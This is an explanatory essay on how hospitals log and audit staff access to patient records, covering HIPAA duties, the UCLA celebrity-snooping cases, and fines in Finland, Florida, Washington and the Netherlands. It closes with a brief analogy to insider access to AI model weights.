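# Patient-record access auditing, the detection of snooping hospital staff, and its lessons for guarding AI model weights

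## How hospitals log access to patient records, and what model weights are

Patient-record access auditing means automatically logging who opens patients' files in a hospital and checking the log afterwards for people who had no good reason to look. Hospitals hold those files in an electronic health record (EHR), a computer system on which thousands of employees may have accounts. Each of them is an authorized user, meaning that their account lets them open the data whether or not they have a good reason on a particular occasion. An authorized user who opens a record without a work reason is snooping. Passwords and firewalls don't stop this, because the snooper has a valid password and works inside the firewall. Hospitals have had to work out how logs can help against people who already have permission for more than twenty years. Companies that develop AI models now face the same problem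 with staff who can reach the files a model consists of.

### What a log holds

An access log, or audit trail, is the automatic record of who opened which patient's file, when, and what they did there. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, printed sample rows from the log of Epic, a commercial EHR system. Here are five of them, with codes in place of names:

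| Time | Worker | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 5, 2020, 02:14:25 | A | 1 | Flowsheets data saved |
| April 5, 2020, 02:15:00 | A | 1 | Chart review: encounters tab selected |
| April 5, 2020, 02:22:23 | A | 1 | Chart review: medications tab selected |
| December 3, 2020, 06:33:11 | B | 2 | Snapshot report viewed |
| December 3, 2020, 06:34:41 | B | 2 | Chart review: notes |

The time is exact to the second. The action column is also detailed. Li and colleagues counted 650 distinct actions in four months of log data, down to which tab somebody clicked. The worker column holds a code that identifies an account, which the hospital can match to a name. If A had left a screen unlocked and a visitor had used it, the rows would look the same. The patient column identifies whose file it was, but nothing in the row connects the patient with the worker, such as a ward, an appointment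 or a home address.

No column gives the reason for the access. Worker A saved something to a flowsheet, the grid in which nurses enter vital signs and similar readings, which a curious stranger would be unlikely to do. Worker B only read. B's two rows could equally come from a doctor catching up on a patient before the morning round or a receptionist who recognized the name. The rows also don't show what B did with the information afterward, such as whether B read the notes to someone over the phone.

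The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes the federal rules on medical privacy, discussed the limits of hospital access logs in the Federal Register (2011), the government's daily journal of rules and proposals. Hospital systems generally did not record why someone opened a record or who ultimately received the information. HHS decided not to make hospitals add a field for the reason, because almost all of them would have had to modify their software and every user would have had to enter a reason at every access. Over 60% of those who had commented on the point in 2010 wanted to leave the reason out, while almost 20% thought that a list without reasons would be useless to patients.

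The quality of the logs also varies. A hospital usually runs several systems with separate logs, so one patient's access history may be split among them. Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, point out that vendors differ in what information they store and in how much detail, and that the logs contain inaccuracies of varying degree. Still, the logs show who opened a record and when well enough that lawyers in malpractice suits can use them to establish whether a clinician opened an important note immediately or hours late.

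### Why hospitals leave access broad

An obvious remedy would be to open each record only to the people who are treating that patient. The trouble is that nobody can draw up the list. Li and colleagues' data come from the neonatal intensive care unit of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, and over four months they contain 2,840,249 actions by 3,303 workers on the records of 382 patients. That is about 15% of all the health care workers in the hospital's EHR system, for the patients of a single unit. (Whether all 3,303 had a reason is just what nobody can read off the log.)

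A patient would recognize few of the people in her access log. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) gives the example of a patient called Alice, who sees her doctor in January and later finds four names in her log: the doctor, a nurse, a radiologist and, in late April, a surgeon. She may well know only the doctor. The nurse works with the doctor, the radiologist reviewed her X-rays for him, and the surgeon operated on her after he referred her. All four had a reason to open her record, but the log does not include those reasons.

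Staff also change departments. Fabbri and LeFevre note that residents and medical students do so as often as once a week, so a hospital that tied permissions to departments would have to update them constantly, and trainees whose permissions lagged behind would be locked out of records. Specialists consult on patients who are not theirs, and emergencies bring in patients no one on shift has seen before. If the system wrongly denies a doctor access to an unconscious patient's allergy list, the patient may die. Letting a clerk read that list by mistake does real but far less serious harm, so hospitals have mostly chosen to risk giving too much access. As a result, many more people can open a given record than have a legitimate reason to.

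Hospitals can narrow access a little with role-based access, which ties permissions to a person's job, so that a billing clerk can open invoices and a nurse can open charts. This works tolerably well for limiting the kinds of information someone may see, but badly for limiting which patients' information they may see, because the job title "nurse" does not identify particular patients. HHS at first proposed to require provisions for access by role, user or context, according to its commentary in Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations*. In the final rule it asked instead for a unique identifier for every user and a procedure for emergencies.

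An emergency override, which hospital staff call "breaking the glass", lets a user past a restriction when care cannot wait and logs the access for later review. An attestation notice is milder. It requires the user to affirm a legitimate reason before the record opens, but does not otherwise restrict access. Vanderbilt's "break-the-glass" policy is much closer to an attestation notice, despite its name. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the policy, which the hospital announced in 2018 for celebrities and other public figures. A warning pops up, and the user types a justification and then decides whether to go ahead, knowing that the hospital may audit the access. This puts a reason on file, but the user can type any reason.

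### Who reads the log

Because a hospital gives nearly all its staff access to patient records, it has to look for improper access afterwards. In a targeted audit, the hospital reviews every access to records it picked in advance, such as those of patients in the news (the celebrity records at UCLA Medical Center are the best-known example). In a random audit, the auditor reviews a random sample of accesses, users or patients. A reactive audit begins with a complaint or a tip, and the auditor then searches the log for the person or patient in question.

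Fabbri and LeFevre found that targeted and reactive audits are the common approaches. Hospitals prefer them to random audits because a random check covers so little of the log. The University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million log records in one week, so an auditor who checked 400 at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing any particular one. But a targeted audit misses the snooper who looks up an ex-wife or a neighbor who isn't in the news, and a reactive audit can't start until somebody suspects something.

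Software can help by raising an alert when, for example, an employee opens the record of a co-worker, a neighbor, a relative or a VIP. Yan and colleagues used a dataset of more than 10 million real accesses from Vanderbilt, which contained over 26,000 alerts. Alerts leave auditors with far fewer accesses to review, but typically still far more than they have time for. Most alerts are also false alarms, because nurses sometimes treat their own neighbors.

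A log might nonetheless work on people before they look, if they believe that someone will read it. Yan and colleagues treat this as a game between an auditor and a would-be snooper. Write $U_u > 0$ for what the snooper gains from a look that no one audits, $U_c < 0$ for what they suffer if someone does, and $\theta$ for the probability of an audit. The snooper's expected payoff is

$$\theta U_c + (1-\theta) U_u,$$

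which is negative as soon as $\theta > U_u/(U_u - U_c)$. If dismissal hurts 99 times as much as the peek pleases, an audit rate just above 1% is enough. The auditor's limit is time. With $d$ alerts of a given type, each costing $V$ hours to investigate, checking a share $\theta$ of them costs $\theta V d$ hours, and the sum over all types cannot exceed the budget. At 1,000 alerts a day and half an hour each, a 1% rate costs five hours a day, which sounds affordable.

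The model depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that auditing a guilty access always exposes it. In practice, an auditor whose log has no reason field has to find out from another source whether the user had a work reason to open the record. The second is that snoopers know the odds of being caught and weigh them, which a bored employee on a night shift may well not do. Yan and colleagues found that adding well-chosen warnings improved the auditor's result considerably, but they calculated this from real access data and hypothetical attackers, and did not observe how employees respond to warnings.

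### What HIPAA requires

In the United States the legal duty to keep and read these logs comes from HIPAA, the health privacy law of 1996, through two sets of regulations that HHS wrote under it: the Security Rule, on electronic systems, and the Privacy Rule, on who may use and disclose health information. The current text of the Security Rule is in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations). Three duties in it matter most here:

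- Audit controls, section 164.312(b). A hospital must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in the systems that hold electronic health information.
- Information system activity review, section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D). It must have procedures to review the records of that activity regularly, audit logs included.
- Sanction policy, section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(C). It must apply appropriate sanctions to staff who fail to comply with its security policies.

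HHS does not define "regularly" or set an interval for reviewing logs. Under Section 164.306(b), hospitals decide based on their size, their technical capabilities, the cost of a measure, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks, so one hospital could defend a daily review and another a quarterly one. In practice, HHS has set an outer limit by penalizing hospitals that left their logs unread.

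HHS labels some of its specifications "required" and others "addressable". If an addressable measure is unreasonable in a hospital's circumstances, the hospital may document why and use an equivalent where that makes sense. Reviewing activity and sanctioning staff are required, while the procedures for granting and modifying an individual's access are addressable. On paper, at least, HHS is therefore stricter about how a hospital responds to what staff have already done than about how it grants them access.

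Section 164.528 of the Privacy Rule gives patients the right to an accounting of disclosures. On request, a hospital must list the disclosures of a patient's information over the previous six years, with the date, recipient, description and purpose of each. The list is nearly useless against snooping because a disclosure is a release to someone outside the organization, so an employee's look at a record does not count. HHS's *Right to an Accounting of Disclosures* confirms that hospitals also need not document what they use or disclose for treatment, payment or health care operations. Some hospitals told HHS in 2010 that patients had withdrawn their requests when they realized the list would not include improper access by staff.

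### The access reports that patients never got

In the HITECH Act of 2009, Congress told HHS to extend the accounting of disclosures to those made for treatment, payment and operations through an electronic health record. HHS went further on May 31, 2011, when it proposed in the Federal Register to give every patient a right to an "access report" covering three years. The report would list the date, time and name for each access to the patient's electronic records, by employees as well as outsiders. It would also give the user's action and the information they opened, where the log held these. The sample report had a single entry: October 10, 2011, 2:30 p.m., Andrew John, viewed.

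HHS argued that it would cost little, because hospitals that obeyed the Security Rule already had the logs. They would need few new systems, and the work would grow only with the number of requests. A patient could also ask about one named person. This partly makes up for the missing reason field, because a patient can recognize names that an auditor would not, such as that of an ex-husband's new partner.

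Hospitals doubted that anyone wanted the reports. In 2010, more than 90 organizations had told HHS that they had received fewer than 20 requests each for the existing accounting since 2003, and almost 30 had received none. This may be weak evidence about demand for a better report, given what the accounting left out. The American Hospital Association was among the industry groups that pressed HHS to drop or rework the plan, according to Hunton's *HHS Pressured to Drop Access Report Provision in Proposed Rule*. Goar's *Battle Lines Drawn* (2018) recounts that HHS shelved the plan after this resistance. In May 2018 the federal regulatory agenda listed the proposal for withdrawal, according to Mondaq's *A New HIPAA Accounting Rule on the Horizon*. That December, HHS again asked the public how to carry out what Congress had ordered in 2009 (Federal Register, *Request for Information on Modifying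 HIPAA Rules To Improve Coordinated Care*, 2018). The exception for treatment, payment and operations was still in force (Code of Federal Regulations, *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information*, 2020).

### The stalled revision of the Security Rule

The Security Rule may change, though not soon. HHS issued a proposed overhaul in late December 2024 and published it in January 2025. Among other things, it would make hospitals encrypt data, require more than a password at login, divide up their networks and commission penetration tests every year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. These measures mostly guard against intruders and would do little about an employee who logs in properly and reads a record without a valid reason. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organizations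 joined a letter asking it to withdraw the proposal.

HHS has moved the target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), interprets the new date as a sign that HHS still means to finalize something, probably the less controversial parts. Meanwhile, the existing duties remain in force. The wording of the audit-controls standard is unchanged in the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, current to July 9, 2026, which lists the section as last amended in 2013.

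### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that make up the model, which the developer's computers adjust during training. They are stored in files that can be copied, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's knowledge or consent. Some of the developer's staff need access to these files to train the model further, test it or serve it to customers. Even if the developer keeps this group small, its members are in much the same position as a nurse with an EHR account. They already have permission, so only their purpose separates proper use from improper. An engineer who loads the weights for an experiment and one who loads them to see how a copy might be stolen could produce the same log rows, each listing an account, a file, an action and a time.

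## UCLA Medical Center, 2004 to 2011

UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles treats many famous patients, and for years some of its staff opened those patients' files out of curiosity or, in at least one case, for money. Investigations by reporters, state inspectors and federal prosecutors make it possible to trace who looked, who noticed and what happened next. The case involves three hospitals in one health system: the main hospital in Westwood, a psychiatric hospital, and a general hospital in Santa Monica. The access logs usually recorded the snooping the day it happened, but often nobody searched them until a patient, a newspaper or a state inspector prompted a search.

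### Warnings before 2006

UCLA fired a group of workers in 1995 for looking up the records of colleagues and celebrities, including Tom Cruise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snooping in records has a history at UCLA*. One of them, James Duckstad, told the paper that he did it out of boredom on the night shift and that the whole hospital heard about the firings. In 2001, a nurse opened the file of Mariah Carey, then a patient in the psychiatric unit, and asked her for an autograph, according to a former colleague. UCLA fired the nurse too.

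James Tenney, an administrative assistant at UCLA who was also a patient there, uncovered the next case. When he came back from leave in 2003, his boss asked questions about his health that made him suspect she had read his file. He requested a printout of everyone who had opened it and found her name and that of the doctor who directed the children's health center. In August 2004 a UCLA official confirmed in a confidential letter to his union that both had looked improperly. According to the union, both were also responsible for training staff in the new federal privacy law. An auditor might have passed over those entries because doctors routinely read charts, but Tenney knew that neither of them was treating him.

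In October and November 2004, representatives of two celebrities complained to UCLA that the national press had published details of their clients' hospital stays. One said he had heard that the information came from an inside source at the hospital. State inspectors did not link both files to Lawanda Jackson, an administrative specialist, until 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospital scandal grows*. In July 2008, UCLA suspended a second worker, who had opened one of the files twice in 2005.

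In September 2005, the pop star Britney Spears gave birth to her first son at UCLA's Santa Monica hospital. The hospital had given her an alias, but the staff knew who she was. One employee told inspectors that colleagues tried to open her record "within minutes" of her admission, and her baby's record shortly afterwards, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2008). Over three days, 19 employees and 5 doctors opened one or both records without a work reason. Six more people did so from the Westwood hospital, where she was not a patient.

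UCLA found and disciplined these people itself. The law also required it to report the breach to the state, but it did not. The state learned of the breach two and a half years later, when a media report prompted an inspection on March 17, 2008, according to another of the department's 2008 statements of deficiencies.

### Farrah Fawcett's test

The actress Farrah Fawcett learned in September 2006 that she had cancer, and UCLA treated her under an alias. Stories about her illness kept appearing in the tabloid *National Enquirer* soon after her visits, and she became convinced that someone at UCLA was the source. Carole Klove, the hospital's chief privacy officer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fawcett's cancer file breached* (2008) that the hospital was monitoring access to some of her records and had found no breach.

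Fawcett then devised a test, which she described in an interview that the paper published in 2009 (the Los Angeles Times' *Farrah Fawcett*). It went as follows:

1. In May 2007 she found out that the cancer had returned. She agreed with her doctor that only the two of them would know.
2. She did not tell her son, her companion Ryan O'Neal or her girlfriends, as she recalled in a documentary quoted in ABC News' *Big Business of Selling Celebrity Secrets*. If the news came out anyway, friends and family could not be the source.
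3. About four days after the diagnosis, the *Enquirer* had the story, under the headline "Farrah's Cancer Is Back!"
4. She complained to another of her doctors, and UCLA searched records systems that it had not been watching. It found that one worker with no part in her treatment had opened her records more often than her own doctors had.

Fawcett let very few people know a fact so that its appearance elsewhere would reveal a leak, a method one might call planting information. The fact was true, which weakens the test a little. The *Enquirer* had already reported that she was near death, and a tabloid that prints enough alarming stories will sometimes be right by luck. Luck is unlikely here because the *Enquirer* got the story right within four days, but an invented detail would have ruled it out almost entirely.

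The test also could not show who leaked the diagnosis. Other UCLA staff may have learned of it through routine work, such as handling a scan or booking an appointment. But Fawcett had shown that UCLA should search again, and more widely, and UCLA then found a suspect in the log.

### What UCLA could not see

The worker was Lawanda Jackson, who had been at UCLA since she was 16 and supported the nursing administration. UCLA concluded that she had improperly opened the files of 61 patients, 33 of them well known, including Maria Shriver, then California's first lady. It moved to fire her in May 2007. The Los Angeles Times' *Just 'nosy,' says figure in medical data scandal* explains that UCLA first told reporters it had fired her, then said she had resigned in July before it could. Fawcett's lawyers spent nine months asking for her name. UCLA gave it to them in April 2008, after the newspaper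 asked about employees named Jackson.

UCLA also reviewed Jackson's work e-mails and phone calls and found no sign that she had passed anything on. This was very weak evidence of innocence, because someone who sells stories to a tabloid has little reason to do it from her desk. UCLA could not get her personal phone or bank records without a subpoena or her cooperation. Yet it gave the lack of evidence as its reason for not referring the case to criminal authorities, who could have investigated further.

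A federal grand jury indicted Jackson on April 9, 2008, on a charge of obtaining health information for commercial advantage. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former UCLA Hospital Employee Indicted for Selling Information from Celebrities' Medical Files* (2008), a media outlet had paid her at least $4,600 through checks made out to her husband. A source told the Los Angeles Times for *Ex-worker indicted in celebrity patient leaks* that the outlet was the *Enquirer*. The arrangement ran from about 2006 until at least May 21, 2007, shortly after the story prompted by Fawcett's test.

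The day before the indictment, Jackson had told the paper that she was only being nosy and didn't do it for money. She pleaded guilty that December but died of cancer in March 2009, before sentencing, so prosecutors moved to dismiss the case. Her lawyer had expected probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-hospital worker who admitted to leaking records dies*. Prosecutors had not charged the *Enquirer* at that point.

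Jackson's account was quite possibly true of most of the files she opened. She looked at the records of more than two dozen people who weren't famous, and a tabloid would probably have paid little or nothing for those. The log can't show which files she sold.

UCLA's count of 61 patients was also far too low. In the summer of 2008 state inspectors put the figure at 939, from April 2003 to May 2007. Jackson had been using her supervisor's password, so the log recorded those accesses under the supervisor's account. The inspectors connected them to Jackson by examining her workstation. A search of Jackson's own account would have missed them, and in a review of the supervisor's account they might have looked like the work of someone with wide responsibilities. Feinberg, the chief executive of the hospital system, conceded that UCLA should have detected her years earlier.

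### Britney Spears's second admission

Spears entered UCLA's psychiatric hospital on January 31, 2008. That morning Klove e-mailed all employees, without mentioning Spears, to remind them that they could open records only for work and could lose their jobs for a violation. Auditors checked access to Spears's records continually "from the minute she came in", Klove said in the Los Angeles Times article *Hospital to punish snooping on Spears*.

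*UCLA Health System statement on patient confidentiality* (2008) says a February audit uncovered the breach. In March the newspaper reported that UCLA was taking steps to fire 13 employees, had suspended six others and planned to discipline six doctors. Most of them found older records from Spears's other treatment at UCLA but did not reach her psychiatric records, because the psychiatric hospital blocks everyone without the right credentials.

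UCLA later gave out figures for both of Spears's stays, with some appeals still open for 2008. They appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors got off lighter in records case*:

| Stay | Doctors who looked | Other staff who looked |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, birth of her son | 5, all disciplined and fined | 25: 21 suspended, 4 fired |
| 2008, psychiatric admission | 9, all suspended | 14, all dismissed, resigned or retired |

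UCLA punished staff other than doctors much more harshly in 2008 than in 2005, but no doctor lost a job either time. UCLA explained that doctors answer to a body of their peers, while other employees answer to the human resources department. Feinberg acknowledged that doctors had perhaps been treated more leniently and promised to end the disparity.

These figures fit poorly with Yan and colleagues' model, in which a snooper weighs the chance of an audit against the penalty. For Spears in 2008, an audit was close to certain, and the penalty for most staff was dismissal. UCLA had punished 30 people for looking at her records less than three years before. Inspectors also noted that the employees who looked in 2005 had received privacy training and signed confidentiality agreements. Under the model, hardly anyone who believed they faced these risks would have looked in 2008, but 23 people did.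 Either they did not believe anyone was checking, or they typed in the name without thinking.

Even this audit did not catch everyone. An undergraduate who worked in patient affairs told the *Daily Bruin*, the student newspaper, that her office shared user names and passwords and that a co-worker had typed in Spears's name on the morning of the admission. Nobody had disciplined the student. Dissent (2008) remarked in *More Snooping Into UCLA Medical Records*, a post on a data-breach blog, that shared logins were part of the problem. When staff share a login, auditors can tell from the log that somebody in the office looked, but not who.

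### How the count reached 127

The *Los Angeles Times* story of March 2008 set off the state's investigation. UCLA at first treated the Spears breach as an anomaly. In early April, when the paper asked Klove whether staff had improperly opened other prominent patients' records besides Fawcett's, she answered, "Not to my knowledge." Within days UCLA acknowledged the breaches of the 61 patients' records, which it had known about since May 2007. California Healthline's *Medical Privacy Lapses at UCLA Facilities Spark Investigations* reported that UCLA had told neither those patients nor the state until then.

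The number of staff found to have looked at patients' records rose with each state report. By mid-April the state and UCLA had counted 53 people who had looked at Spears's records in the two episodes. In May the state identified 13 more, from physicians to a volunteer (Ruth, 2008, *13 more involved in file breach*). That brought the total for all patients to 68, according to California Healthline's *State Report Finds More People Involved in UCLA Data Breaches*. In the summer the state added 59 employees who had looked at records between January 2004 and June 2006, bringing the total to 127.

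UCLA already had at least some of this information on file. The department's July 2008 statement of deficiencies draws on the hospital's own "Privacy Notes" for an audit of exactly that period. In these notes, the inspectors found that five employees of another UCLA hospital had opened the record of a patient whose only recorded contact with the health system dated from 1992. An auditor could find this suspicious even without a field recording the reason for each access. The inspectors also found that a form UCLA had filled in about its employees' breaches did not match its other documents.

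By the time the state identified the 59, only 24 of them still worked at UCLA. The hospital proposed to fire seven, suspend six and warn eight, with three cases still open. Because the snoopers were found two to four years late, the hospital could no longer discipline the other 35.

The total of 127 is best read as a minimum, because it covers only the patients and periods that somebody chose to examine, and UCLA's everyday auditing was narrow. In April 2008 the hospital was auditing the records of 72 high-profile patients each day, while Cedars-Sinai reviewed ten times as many. Neither list would have helped Tenney or most of the 939 patients whose records Jackson viewed.

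### Three more people look

On April 7, 2008, while the scandal was in the news every few days, Feinberg and a colleague e-mailed all UCLA health employees that the hospital could electronically audit access to records and was doing so. In mid-April, two nurses and an emergency room technician opened another well-known patient's computerized record without a work reason. UCLA fired one nurse and gave the other two warnings.

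The hospital probably found this breach itself. The department's July 3, 2008 statement of deficiencies describes a May 16 investigation into the record of a "Patient D" that began with a report from UCLA. The statement does not name the patient, but the timing fits.

General deterrence, the effect that punishing some people has on everyone else, was incomplete in this episode. Three people looked within a couple of weeks of that e-mail, when almost anyone at UCLA must have known that colleagues were losing their jobs for the same thing. The crackdown may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many would have looked without it. The drop from 23 snoopers in January and February to three is not enough to show that it did. Spears had helicopters over the hospital throughout her stay, and the April patient may have interested fewer people. The auditors may also have missed some snoopers,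 as they had with Spears.

If staff learned that two of the three had kept their jobs, they might reasonably have concluded that the threat of dismissal was less firm than it sounded.

### New laws, fines and a prison sentence

The breaches led California to change its law. In 2008 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed two bills, AB 211 and SB 541, according to Nelson Hardiman's *Privacy Breach Fines May be Harbinger of Expanding State Enforcement*. From January 1, 2009, the state could fine a hospital up to $25,000 for each patient whose information someone accessed unlawfully, and up to $17,500 for each further access to the same patient's information. Because hospitals had to pay for their employees' snooping, they had a direct reason to find it before the state did. But a hospital that found and reported more breaches also risked more fines. While the legislation was pending, the California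 Hospital Association had worried that the state would penalize hospitals for rogue employees even when the hospitals had taken proper precautions.

According to ProPublica, Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Bellflower received one of the early fines, $250,000 in May 2009, for failing to protect the privacy of Nadya Suleman, the mother of octuplets. The state later fined UCLA $95,000 over the records of Michael Jackson, whom an ambulance had brought to its Westwood hospital in June 2009.

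The California Department of Public Health's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2010) almost certainly describes this case, though it does not name the patient. Two UCLA employees and two people from an outside billing company opened a deceased patient's record between June 30 and July 9, 2009. One of the four opened it twice, making five accesses in all. At the maximum rates, the fine is $25,000 for the first access and $17,500 for each of the other four, which adds up to exactly $95,000.

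All four had signed privacy pledges between March and May 2008. The two from the billing company admitted they were curious. This time UCLA reacted within weeks, putting its two employees on leave in July, reporting them to the state in August and dismissing both by September 4.

Four people snooped on Jackson's records, compared with 30 and then 23 on Spears's, even though he was one of the most famous men in the world. This is the best evidence in the case that UCLA's measures had some effect, but it is weak. Jackson was already dead when he arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospitals to pay $865,500 for breaches of celebrities' privacy*, so there was no weeklong stay and much less in his file to be curious about. UCLA had also begun to require users to give their reasons for looking at clinical records, which may have stopped people who had no fear of punishment, perhaps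 just by making them pause.

Federal prosecutors pursued a second UCLA employee, Huping Zhou. In January 2010, after leaving UCLA, he pleaded guilty to four counts of illegally reading confidential medical records, mostly those of celebrities and other high-profile patients. In April a court sentenced him to four months in federal prison. That was severe compared with the probation that Lawanda Jackson, who had sold what she read, had been expecting.

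HHS opened investigations in June 2009 after complaints on behalf of two celebrity patients, and UCLA settled in July 2011 for $865,500 without admitting liability. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the university lists what its investigators found. Numerous employees had repeatedly examined patients' records without a permissible reason in the fall of 2005 and again between January 31 and February 2, 2008, the first three days of Spears's psychiatric stay. A worker in the office of the director of nursing, whose description fits Lawanda Jackson, had done the same with many patients' records from 2005 to 2008. (UCLA had begun to dismiss Jackson in May 2007, so the dates are presumably approximate.) Investigators also found that UCLA had not trained all its staff, punished snoopers appropriately, documented its training and punishments, or reduced the risk of improper access to a reasonable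 level.

HHS did not list a failure to review access logs among these findings, although the Security Rule already required hospitals to review them. The settlement dealt mainly with training, sanctions and supervision. UCLA had to report each violation by an employee to HHS within 30 days. For three years, it also had to accept an independent monitor, who would make unannounced visits at least twice a year.

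## Hospitals penalised for logs they did not review

Since the UCLA settlement, regulators in the United States and the Netherlands have made hospitals pay for not reviewing their access logs. Before the settlement, Finland had to compensate a patient whose hospital's log recorded too little for a review to reveal much.

### A log without names

In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states, ruled on the case of a nurse with HIV, whose name it kept secret. She had been a patient at the infectious diseases clinic of a Finnish public hospital since 1987, and from 1989 to 1994 she worked on temporary contracts in the same hospital's eye clinic.

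Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. At the time, all hospital staff could look up any patient's diagnosis and doctor in the patient register. After she told her doctor that summer, the hospital let only the clinic treating a patient see that patient's records, and it registered her under a false name. These changes could not undo any earlier access by her colleagues.

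In 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had opened her file. The director of the hospital's archives replied that this was impossible because the system kept only the five most recent consultations of a file and recorded the working unit, not the person. Even those records were deleted once the file went back to the archives.

A receptionist, a nurse, a doctor, a laboratory worker and a secretary could fill all five entries in one ordinary visit, pushing out the entry of anyone who had looked the day before. If an entry for the eye clinic had survived on her record, it would have been suspicious, because she worked there and was a patient elsewhere, but it would not have shown which person in the clinic had looked.

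She sued the health authority in 2000 and lost. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had opened her record unlawfully, and ordered her to pay the other side's costs. This was a fair reading, since her colleagues could have learned of her illness another way, such as by seeing her in the waiting room. A full log might have proved her right or cleared the hospital.

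The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in 2008 that Finland had violated a patient's right to respect for private life. In its view, the Finnish courts had left her to prove the snooping without considering the hospital's poor record keeping. It found that she would have been in a better position to make her case if the hospital had limited access to the people treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened her file. The court awarded her €8,000 for distress, €5,771.80 for the costs she had to pay, and €20,000 for legal expenses.

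The Finnish government had argued that no hospital could check every request for a record in advance, because staff often need records urgently. American hospitals leave access broad for the same reason. The judges nevertheless wrote that patients need protection that would "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place". No large hospital could meet that standard if it were read literally. The passage about the log is more practical, and in March 1998, after the county authorities criticised it, the hospital had started to record each person who opened a file.

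James Tenney at UCLA had a printout of names, which the Finnish nurse lacked. The access report that HHS shelved would have given every American patient a similar list.

### Logins that outlived the job

Memorial Healthcare System runs six hospitals in South Florida, and its log did identify accounts. According to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017), somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open Memorial's records every day from April 2011 to April 2012 without anyone at Memorial noticing. This affected 80,000 people.

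Memorial reported to HHS that improper access by its own employees and improper disclosure to staff of affiliated offices had exposed 115,143 people's information, including names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Insurance Journal's *Florida Hospital Company Reaches $5.5M Settlement Over Stolen Patient Info* (2017) reported that two employees had stolen patients' information as part of a plan to file phony tax returns.

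HHS objected to two failures. Memorial had no working procedure for reviewing and ending people's access, and it did not regularly review what users of its systems were doing. Its own risk analyses had identified the second problem several times between 2007 and 2012. Memorial paid $5.5 million, more than six times what UCLA had paid. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *OCR Settlement Emphasizes Importance of Audit Controls* noted that this matched the largest penalty against a single organization up to then. (OCR is the Office for Civil Rights, the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA.)

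This kind of misuse should be much easier to find than a nurse snooping out of curiosity. Someone who has left the job has no reason to open any chart, so every entry under that login was improper. Memorial could have found it by comparing active accounts with a list of current staff. Memorial probably missed it because the person had worked for a separate doctor's office, which may never have reported the departure.

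The problem continued after the settlement, even in Florida. In October 2018 a woman treated at a BayCare Health System facility complained to HHS that a stranger had contacted her. The stranger had photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. When it announced a settlement, HHS (2025) said the login used to view the records belonged to a former non-clinical employee of a doctor's practice, which had access to BayCare's records because the two shared patients.

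HHS listed a failure to regularly review system activity among BayCare's potential violations, along with failures in granting access and reducing risk. BayCare paid $800,000 and accepted two years of monitoring. The settlement came more than six and a half years after the complaint, which is slow for a deterrent. The investigation began only because the person with the records contacted the patient, and HHS might never have learned of someone who kept quiet.

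The BayCare settlement shows that HHS still enforces the duty to review logs, but it also pursues cases that don't involve insiders. Two other settlements HHS announced in the summer of 2025, with Syracuse ASC and the accounting firm BST & Co., concerned ransomware, in which attackers lock an organization's files and demand payment.

### Security guards in the charts

HHS investigated 23 emergency department security guards at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, all current employees with their own logins, who had allegedly opened the records of 419 patients without a work reason. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported that the guards could see addresses, insurance information and some treatment notes. The hospital paid $240,000 in 2023 without admitting liability. It agreed to analyze its risks, plan how to reduce them, and let HHS monitor it for two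 years.

HHS did not announce why the guards had looked. Since 23 people in one department did it, some of them probably knew about the others and had come to think of it as normal. They opened the records of about 18 patients each on average, so the snooping went beyond a single incident with a famous patient.

Paul Redding, who works for a company that sells HIPAA compliance software, asked why security guards could open medical records at all. A guard may need to know which room a patient is in, but it is hard to think of a reason for one to read treatment notes. Role-based access can at least keep a whole occupation out of a category of information, but Yakima apparently did not use it that way. An auditor could have found the problem from a list of the job titles of everyone who had opened treatment notes, without examining individual accesses.

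HHS evidently does not set fines by the number of patients affected, so a hospital cannot easily work out what a given amount of undetected snooping might cost it. Yakima paid about $573 per patient and Memorial about $48. At Yakima's rate, Memorial would have owed some $66 million. BayCare paid more than three times as much as Yakima in a case that began with one woman's complaint. These figures don't support Redding's further view that Yakima's fine was a warning to hospitals with bigger breaches because the amount would be "magnified many times over" for a typical one.

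### Eighty-five people in one file

In January 2018 HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, admitted Samantha de Jong, a Dutch reality television star known as Barbie. *Hague hospital fined €460,000 for not protecting patient's privacy* (NL Times, 2019) names her, while the official documents refer only to a well-known Dutch person. The hospital noticed how many people had opened her file, investigated, and reported a breach on April 4, before the press covered it.

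It found that 197 employees had opened the file. It first counted 100 of them as unauthorized and later corrected this to 85. Even for this patient, most of the employees in the log, 112 of them, had a legitimate reason to open the file.

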